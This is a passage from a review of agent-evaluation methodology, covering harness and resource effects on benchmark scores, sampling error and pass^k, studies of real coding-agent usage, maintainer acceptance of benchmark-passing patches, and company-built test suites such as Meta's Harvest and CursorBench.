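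*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found smaller effects. It combined ten models with seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for partly finished work. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. Models with higher average scores tended to be less sensitive to the harness.

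*Harness-Bench* ran each task only once per combination, so the gap between the best and worst of seven noisy scores is partly luck. The researchers tested this by choosing a harness for each model on some of the tasks and checking the choice on the rest. Compared with using one good harness for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. For most of these models, avoiding a bad harness probably matters more than finding the best one.

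### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings that differed only in computing resources. The strictest setting gave each task the memory and processing power that the benchmark specifies and stopped any run that exceeded them. The loosest set no cap, and the model scored 6 points higher under it than under the strictest.

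Tripling the specified resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but made no clear difference to the score, because most of the agents that crashed were already failing. Increasing the resources further raised the score by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the agent was solving tasks that it couldn't solve with less. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large set of data science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit, while others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. A memory limit can therefore favour one language model over another.

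The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

The evidence on time limits is weaker. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they didn't measure the effect. Terminal-Bench used the engineers' method to recalibrate its time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

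### What to hold fixed

A comparison of two models should keep these conditions the same:

- The model version, which should not change partway through a test. Kapoor and colleagues report that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that resellers may serve compressed versions of it.
- The harness, including its prompts and the way it shortens long histories.
- The tools and the information they reach, such as the document collection behind a search tool.
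- The budget of money, tokens (the units of text that models process) and steps. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its accuracy just by spending more, for example by answering several times and taking a majority vote.
- The rule for retries. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, reruns a task only after an infrastructure failure such as a dropped connection. Rerunning the agent's own failures would measure its best attempt. In Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt but 52.9% when one success in five was enough.
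- The environment, including memory, processors, time limits and software packages.
- The verifier and the version of the tasks. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 that Buchanan and colleagues studied moved scores by up to 12 points.

Whether to fix the harness depends on the comparison. A buyer choosing between two products should test each with its own harness, because that is what the buyer will use. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The lower figure would mislead someone buying Claude Code. Each product should also keep its own tools, budgets and limits, but the tasks, verifier and retry rule should be the same for both. If one product does better in such a test, the buyer can't tell whether the model or the harness made the difference.

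Comparing models with a single common harness can mislead someone choosing a model to build on. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each configuration ten times. With their own minimal harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%. Either harness alone would have given a precise estimate of the gap between the two models, but that gap was 32.1 percentage points with the first harness and 0.5 with the second.

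Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how far such rankings can be trusted. Their reliability coefficient for a ranking of models on one benchmark is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_H}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and harnesses. The terms $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MH}^2$ measure how much the models' relative performance depends on the task and on the harness, respectively, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. There are $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses. A value of 1 means that the ranking reflects only persistent differences between models.

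Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain $n_T$ but does not change $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H$. Even with infinitely many tasks, reliability for models would rise by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks, and on Online Mind2Web it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine, reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841 for models and between 0.935 and 0.994 for combinations of model and harness. Most of the benchmarks had results for only two or three harnesses, so the estimates for models are rough. Still, the difference is large enough to support reading most agent leaderboards as rankings of products. Epoch AI reports a separate Terminal-Bench score for each combination.

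Testing models with several harnesses or on several benchmarks makes a ranking of models more trustworthy. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even with everything held fixed, a score depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain and on how each run happens to go. If an agent succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, and the tasks are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of its score is

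$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 132 tasks and a success rate of 55%, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 8.5 points either way. A one-point lead on such a test is little more than one task and is almost no evidence that the leader is better.

If two agents at this level took separate tests of 132 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 6.1 points, and a lead would have to reach 12 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task reduces the standard error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models this way and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as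 that of a single score. By that rule, a lead on the 132 tasks would have to reach about 8.5 points to be significant.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the error. Wang splits the variance of a result into a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to differences between runs on the same task. If every task is run $K$ times, then

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

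Suppose an agent always solves 40% of the 132 tasks, never solves 30%, and solves the other 30% half the time. Its average score is 55%. The standard error is 4.3 points with one run and 3.7 with ten, and additional runs cannot reduce it below 3.6.

Repetition helps more in a paired comparison of similar models, where using the same tasks for both has already removed much of the variation due to the choice of tasks. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run and no pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

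Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variation between runs in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Across ten runs of the same agent on the same 500 tasks, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. Runs still varied at temperature zero, the setting that makes the model's choice of words least random. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and broke the code, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

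They calculate that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These figures apply only to differences on those 500 tasks. To show that the better agent would also win on new tasks of the same kind, the analysis must also account for the choice of tasks. Repeating runs doesn't correct a faulty verifier, which may reject the same good patch in every run.

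### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. To measure this, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. It suits work such as customer service, where many people make the same request and each needs it handled correctly.

If every attempt is independent and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8$, or 43%. But this assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. If $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$, and attempts at the same task are independent, then

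$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^k.$$

If the agent instead always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 is 58%. If it always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and never on the rest, pass^8 is 90%. For a given average, pass^8 is lowest when all tasks are equally difficult, and it rises as the failures become concentrated in fewer tasks.

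Differences in task difficulty can have a large effect on pass^5. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks per attempt in the minimal harness. If all tasks were equally difficult, its pass^5 would be about 10%, but the measured value was 49.1%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that such deviations can also occur when attempts are not independent. For example, an outage during one afternoon of testing could spoil several attempts at once.

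Testers therefore need to measure pass^k by repeating tasks, since they can't calculate it from the average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates it from $m$ runs per task, of which $c_i$ succeed, as

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{c_i}{k} \bigg/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

pass^$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. A task with 8 successes in 10 runs contributes 56/252, or 22%, to pass^5. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also sorts tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves, which a company can use to see which requests it might safely automate.

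Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success by averaging $(2p_i - 1)^2$ over tasks, where $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. They treat consistency as one of several aspects of reliability. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. How much this matters depends on the harm a failed attempt does. A programmer can discard a bad patch and run the agent again, but a customer whose flight the agent wrongly cancelled may not get the seat back.

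## Observations of how agents are used

Repeated runs can make a score precise, but the score still covers only the benchmark's tasks. Researchers have read logs of people working with deployed agents to find out whether those tasks resemble real requests. A few have also checked whether agents with higher scores do better at real work.

### What developers ask for

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which developers used a coding agent inside programming software from JetBrains, the researchers' employer. They analysed only the developers' messages, about 14,000 in total. A language model classified each message by its main request into one of 16 types, such as bug fix, planning or code review. The same model labelled the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

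| Type of request | SWE-bench Pro tasks | Messages in long JetBrains sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

In the real sessions, "everything else" includes general programming questions (9.7%) and requests to explain the project's own code (6.1%). Developers also asked the agent to plan changes, review code and run commands, and they often switched between types of request within a session.

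The comparison covers only sessions with at least three user messages, a third of the sample. Developers sent a single message in about half of all sessions, and Slinko and colleagues note that including these sessions would give a different mix.

Part of the contrast also arises because the researchers counted messages rather than whole jobs. A SWE-bench Pro task puts the whole job into one message, and the agent plans the change and runs the tests without being told to. A developer who asks for a plan, then for the feature, then for a test run has sent three messages, and only one of them counts as a feature request. The table therefore shows that developers talk to an agent about much more than features and fixes, but not that features and fixes make up fewer than half of their jobs.

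The labels are imperfect too. When three language models labelled the same 100 sessions, pairs of them agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average. The researchers checked samples by hand while writing the definitions, but they have no set of human labels to measure the classifier's accuracy. Errors could move the shares by several points, though they probably can't explain a gap of almost 50 points.

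### The TaskFlow Alignment Score

Slinko and colleagues summarize a collection of sessions as a "task flow", which consists of three probability distributions: how many messages the sessions contain, how often each type of message occurs, and how often one type follows another. They compare a benchmark's task flow with that of its intended users by means of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. To calculate it, average the two distributions to get a midpoint, measure how far each distribution is from the midpoint, and average those two distances:

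$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of type $i$ in the two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. If someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two collections and draws a message from it, the divergence is the information, in bits, that the message's type gives about which collection it came from.

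With only two types, "feature or fix" and "everything else", the shares in the table are 93.8% and 6.2% for the benchmark and 44.8% and 55.2% for the real sessions. The divergence between them is about 0.23. (The actual calculation uses 13 types and leaves out three, such as greetings, that can't be turned into coding tasks.)

Subtracting each divergence from 1 gives three similarities, $S_L$ for length, $S_T$ for types and $S_R$ for transitions. The TaskFlow Alignment Score is their geometric mean on a scale from 0 to 100:

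$$\text{TFAS} = 100 \times (S_L \, S_T \, S_R)^{1/3}.$$

The similarities are multiplied, so a complete mismatch on any one of them gives a score of 0. The original SWE-bench Pro tasks score 0 against the long JetBrains sessions because every task has one message and every session has at least three.

The researchers then changed the tasks to raise the score, with a method called SWE-TaskFlow. It keeps the code, the requested change and the tests, and changes only the messages. A language model splits the issue into three messages without adding or dropping a requirement, and the agent receives them one after another. This raised the score to 59.6. The researchers also gave some tasks up to three questions about how the existing code behaves, each with a hidden reference answer. The score reached 77.8 when they tuned the number and position of the questions to match the real sessions.

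In a pilot, Slinko and colleagues ran four models three times each on the original and split versions of 700 of the 731 public tasks. Splitting roughly doubled the cost per task. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. A company that budgets from single-message tests could therefore badly underestimate the cost of the same work when its developers reveal their requirements gradually.

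The researchers didn't compare the pilot's scores with any outcome in actual use, so the pilot can't show whether a better-aligned benchmark better predicts results for JetBrains users. The messages are also fixed in advance, whereas a real developer would react if the agent misunderstood the first one.

Slinko and colleagues applied their classifier to three public collections of coding sessions and found a different task flow in each. Planning was more common in one of them than at JetBrains, and requests to run things dominated another. They conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that its makers should name the users they have in mind, measure what those users ask for and state the date of the measurement. They also advise separate tests for rare but consequential requests, such as commands that delete data, because a benchmark that matches common behaviour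 will contain almost none of them.

### How much agent code developers keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), one of those public collections, contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records what the agent does and links it to commits, the saved changes to a project. The September 2026 version has more than 229,000 user messages. Under the researchers' labels, the most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2%), ahead of creating new code (12.1%). Slinko and colleagues sampled longer sessions from the same collection, used different categories, and found that execution and planning dominated. The reported mix of tasks thus depends on the researchers' categories as well as on the users.

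Because the tool records who wrote each line, Baumann and colleagues could measure how much of the agents' code developers kept. In the 47.7% of sessions that could be matched clearly to particular commits, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. Excluding the lines that agents replaced themselves, the share is 65.4%.

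In the first data release, in April 2026, the share was 44.3%. The rise since then is not clear evidence that agents improved, because the two releases cover different developers using different products. The collection grew from 205 repositories to 707, and sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% of the total to 69%.

Developers may discard code that served its purpose, such as a quick draft to see whether an idea works, and they may keep code that is bad. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, more than in sessions where they shared the writing. But a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher survival rate may mean only that those developers checked less.

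### Work outside software

Both collections cover programming, as do many benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Most management and legal tasks are done on computers, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%. Employment is only a rough guide to what agents should be tested on, since programmers may use them far more than managers do.

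In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used research on public administration to draw up criteria for benchmarks of public-sector agents. Under these criteria, a benchmark should use realistic public-sector tasks and connect them into a process in which later steps depend on earlier ones. It should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly. With the help of a language model, they checked 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all the criteria. Cost was reported in 20.7% of the papers, fairness in 1.9%, and both in a single paper.

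The language model was less reliable on some criteria than on others. On a sample that people had also labelled, its labels agreed poorly with theirs about which benchmarks test a connected process (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It marked 27% of the sample as meeting that criterion, while people marked 9%. This does not change the main result, because the requirement to report both cost and fairness was enough to rule out all but one paper, and the model and the people agreed well on those two criteria. Requiring both in one paper is a demanding standard, though, since an agency could take costs from one test and check fairness in another. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest using the criteria to judge how informative a benchmark is.

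### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A benchmark with an unusual task mix could still be useful if its scores predicted results at work. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks that appear in developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation to analyse, seven report the share of tasks passed, and only two state explicitly which ability they are meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues argue that broad claims about coding ability need more evidence, including evidence that the scores predict related outcomes, but they don't conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

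In March 2026 METR published a direct test of one such prediction, that a patch which passes SWE-bench's tests is good enough for the project. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

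They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently differ, or their standards have changed. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 24-point figure is fairer if maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person, which seems reasonable when they don't know the source.

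Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. These faults differ greatly in how much they harm a user. A developer can often tidy up clumsy code in minutes, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug may cause problems before anyone notices. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which accepted a patch if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores still fell by about half.

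The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The conditions weren't entirely realistic for the maintainers either. They could not run the project's automated checks, but they also ignored missing tests, which could have been a reason to reject a patch in real life.

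The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance (standard error 5.5), but the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only the models that had led the field at their release.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure what the maintainers were judging. FrontierCode, one of the nine that Berndt and colleagues examined, has 150 tasks written by maintainers. It combines tests with a language model's assessment of qualities such as whether the patch follows the project's conventions, and a patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. This approach addresses METR's finding more directly than harder tests would, but Berndt and colleagues want evidence that such scores reflect the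 quality they are supposed to measure.

### Whether better scores bring better results

METR's maintainers reviewed patches to old issues, whereas Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a forced change of model to study current work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of the developers who had been using it switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5. The developers didn't choose when to switch, so a change in their results is less likely to reflect a change in their projects or habits.

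Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and measured the share of their pull requests that were merged within seven days. To allow for anything else that changed during those weeks, Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{available}} - F_{\text{suspended}}) - (C_{\text{available}} - C_{\text{suspended}}),$$

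where $F$ is the merge rate of the Fable 5 users and $C$ that of the comparison group in the same periods. The full model also accounts for each developer's usual merge rate. Access to Fable 5 raised the rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) between the week before and the week after. Across six upgrades, Hua also compared the weekly merged pull requests of developers who switched with those of developers who did not. Both groups opened fewer pull requests in the week after a release. Relative to the developers who did not switch, those who did had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%.

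Hua's title is stronger than this evidence warrants, mainly because the merge rate had little room to rise. During the suspension, the Fable 5 users merged 91.8% of all their pull requests within a week, so the rate could have risen by at most about 8 points. The upper end of the interval is about half that. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of accepted cases, typically within half an hour. Such a merge shows that the developer was satisfied, but it is weak evidence that another maintainer would have been. The main analysis also relies on pull requests whose descriptions name the model, which are only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests. When Hua included all of the same developers' pull requests, the estimate was +0.5 points, though Fable 5 contributed to only a small part of that work.

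Still, other measures with more room to improve didn't clearly improve either, including the share of pull requests merged within an hour and the share with failed automated checks. Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the 11-point benchmark lead may be real and still make no difference to these developers. Their pull request descriptions gave no sign that they attempted harder work after an upgrade, but a week is a short time to discover what a new model can do.

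The results are therefore evidence against assuming that a higher benchmark score will lead to more finished work. The higher-scoring model may still have saved time or written cleaner code, and it might have helped with tasks that nobody gave it.

### What observation misses

Logs from real use are valuable because nobody designed the tasks for a test. However, users choose which tasks to give the agent, and their choices depend on how good they think it is. In a survey that Hua cites, engineers and researchers at Anthropic mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. If a company's logs contain few requests for security reviews, evaluators can't tell from the logs whether its developers don't need them or tried one last year and were disappointed.

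Comparing agents by their results in the field is risky. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merge 63.9% of pull requests from Cursor and 43.0% of those from Devin, but some of that gap may come from the people who use each product and the projects they work on. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on human developers in which an author's history with a project and ties to its maintainers did more for acceptance than including tests. Hua found a similar problem when pooling pull requests from July and August. Projects merged those that named Opus 4.8 more often than those that named Fable 5, by 2.6 percentage points. When Hua compared pull requests from the same developer in the same repository, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

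Failed sessions can also be missing from the data. Entire saves a session when the developer commits code, so SWE-chat has no record of sessions where the developer discarded all the work. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. The share of abandoned sessions is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if they made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

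Even an experiment can miss the cases that matter most. In one trial, METR compared how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. For developers who had also taken part in an earlier trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. But according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger and now considers this method unreliable.

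A company that runs its own agent can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning incoming requests to two versions, so that both get the same mix. *REAP* (2026) points out that such live comparisons take weeks to reach statistical significance and can expose users to a worse product in the meantime. They also cover only the requests that users already choose to make.

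## Test suites built from product sessions

A company that runs an agent has a record of its users' sessions. If it can turn those sessions into repeatable tasks, it can test a new model on the kind of work its users ask for without waiting weeks for a live comparison. *REAP* describes the automated pipeline Meta used to build such a test suite, called Harvest, from its developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant.

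### From a prompt to a test

The pipeline has five steps.

1. Link a prompt to a change. Meta logs when a developer accepts the assistant's code and keeps it in a merged change. The pipeline uses only changes that came from a single conversation, so that each change has one request behind it.
2. Filter the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorts each prompt into one of 17 types, and the pipeline drops the types that tests can't check, such as requests to explain code. It also drops automatic template messages and any prompt that cites the merged change by its number, because the agent could look the change up in Meta's internal tools and copy it.
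3. Undo the change in today's codebase. SWE-bench can go back to an old copy of a project, but Meta's code search covers mainly the latest code, and its command-line tools and compilers expire after a set time, for example 30 to 365 days. The pipeline therefore takes the current code and reverses only the change in question. If later edits get in the way, it drops the task.
4. Find relevant tests. Meta's build system suggests tests that the change probably affects. An agent then reads each test and keeps it only if it has a real connection to the changed code. A similar name is not enough.
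5. Run the tests. The pipeline runs each remaining test three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are warm-ups, because early runs often fail for reasons unrelated to the code. A test counts as fail-to-pass if it fails on the third run and its log shows no known infrastructure fault.

The pipeline relies on each test having passed on the current code the last time Meta's systems ran it, and doesn't rerun the tests with the change in place.

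Meta first built the suite in a different order, running each suggested test once and then checking its relevance. Some tests failed that single run only because a machine had crashed or timed out. When Meta later used these tests to score agents, they passed even for an empty patch, which inflated the results. Meta now checks relevance first, which leaves few enough tests to run each one several times. The change raised the number of tasks from 108 to 132.

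Two of the researchers judged a sample of the pipeline's decisions by hand. The prompt classifier matched their final verdicts on 87 of 100 prompts, and the relevance agent matched them on 43 of 50 tests. Before discussing their disagreements, the researchers had agreed with each other on 85% of the prompts and only 70% of the tests, so much of the error is probably in cases that are hard to judge. The prompt classifier's 13 mistakes were mostly harmless, since ten were rejections of usable prompts and only three let through prompts that tests couldn't check.

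### What Harvest measured

The 132 tasks came from tens of thousands of merged changes. Their most common language is Hack, which was developed at Meta. The prompts are the developers' own words and often require knowledge of Meta's internal names and tools. The median change is 39 lines long and touches two files. The median task has only three tests in total, compared with more than 50 for SWE-bench, so Harvest is less likely to catch a patch that fixes one thing and breaks another.

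Meta ran five models three times each, and they solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about one percentage point of it, which is little more than one task. The ranges of their runs also overlapped, so *REAP* treats the order of these three as unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind. Meta could therefore choose among the top three on price or speed.

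Harvest also helped Meta test whether its agent does better when it loads context files, which are developers' notes on the conventions and tools of their part of the codebase. No public benchmark could have answered this question. With a basic harness, the files raised the share of tasks solved by 6.4 percentage points and made runs about 32% slower. With an advanced harness that had roughly three times as many tools, they gave no benefit and sometimes did slight harm. The advanced harness did better than the basic one throughout. The 6.4-point gain represents only about eight tasks, so its exact size is uncertain, but Meta has good reason not to load the files by default in the advanced harness.

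The best model's 58.2% covers only the tasks Meta selected, so it doesn't estimate the share of all requests at Meta that the model could handle. For this first suite, Meta used only sessions with a single prompt from the developer. At JetBrains, about half of all sessions had more than one message. Meta's filters then removed documentation, changes to the look of an interface, and requests that were too vague to test. Few tasks that involved deleting unused code survived, because such deletions rarely make a test fail. Every remaining task led to a merged change that contained some of the assistant's code, which excludes sessions where the developer gave up on the assistant. Among coding requests, these selections probably favour the easier and clearer ones.

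*REAP* also reports that one of the agent's tools, which shows local changes to the code, could leak the solution by revealing the reversed change. Other companies can reuse the method because Meta published its classifier prompts and annotation rules, but they can't run Harvest because the tasks contain Meta's private code.

### CursorBench

Cursor sells a coding agent that can run models from many developers. Its test suite, CursorBench, has had more public attention than Harvest because Cursor publishes a leaderboard. Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks come from sessions of Cursor's own engineering team. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which provides a prompt and a reference solution, much like the first step at Meta. Many of the tasks use Cursor's internal code, and the company refreshes the suite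 every few months.

CursorBench keeps the vague prompts that Harvest filters out. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a task whose prompt is an error report followed by "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake. Such requests have many acceptable answers, and a fixed test would reject some of them, so Cursor uses agents as graders. This avoids the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but an agent can also misjudge a patch, and Jain doesn't report how often Cursor's graders agree with people.

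Jain claims that CursorBench's model rankings match developers' experience in the live product better than those of public benchmarks do. Cursor measures that experience with signals about the agent's output and how people interact with it, and runs controlled experiments, such as removing a search tool for some of its traffic. The JetBrains study lacked this kind of link between test scores and results in use. But outsiders can't check Jain's claim, because he doesn't define the signals and they don't have the tasks or the traffic. The claim is also about Cursor's users, while the tasks come from Cursor's engineers, who probably ask for different things than a bank's developers do.

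Scores from different versions of CursorBench are not comparable. Version 3.0 covered edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 added planning, code review, instruction following and other kinds of task, and version 4.0 added long projects. Composer 2.5, a model that Cursor trained, scored 63.2% on version 3.1, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Cursor lists the same model at 27.7% on version 4.0, which is a much harder test.

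Even a small update can change the ranking. In CursorBench 4.1, Cursor modified some tasks and gave agents more time. Scores for the 37 combinations of model and reasoning effort on both the 4.0 and 4.1 leaderboards changed by between −4.9 and +3.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort led Gemini 4 Argon at high effort by 2.6 points on version 4.0 and trailed it by 2.1 on version 4.1. Some of this is presumably luck, and Cursor warns against reading much into small differences. Terminal-Bench also changes its tasks between versions, but anyone can run an old agent on the new tasks, whereas only Cursor can do so with CursorBench.

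### When the vendor sets the test

Digital Applied objects that Cursor built CursorBench, runs it and scores it while also selling a model that appears on it. A company in this position can favour its own model without faking results, by choosing tasks like those the model trained on, tuning the harness to it, or using graders that prefer its style. The results for Composer 2.5 show that the choice of settings alone can change whether Cursor's model comes out ahead. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer led on CursorBench when every model ran at its default settings in Cursor's command-line program. On Cursor's leaderboard, however, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% and Composer 63.2%.

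The conflict has grown since. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a model that Cursor had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, and *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor's product and, by accident, an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor disclosed this, left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the copy from the data for later models. A model trained on Cursor's user data will still tend to do well on tasks from Cursor sessions. That benefits Cursor's customers, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

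In Cursor's defence, its customers can switch between models within the product and would notice if the ranking were badly wrong. Anthropic calls the company "an unusually neutral judge", but on a page that advertises the high score of Anthropic's own model. The leaderboards are better evidence that Cursor is not bending the test to sell its own models. Grok 4.7, another model that Cursor trained with SpaceXAI, scored 48.6% at its highest setting on version 4.1 and ranks 22nd of 53 entries, far below the leader's 65.4%. Composer 2.5 was 73rd of 81 on version 4.0.

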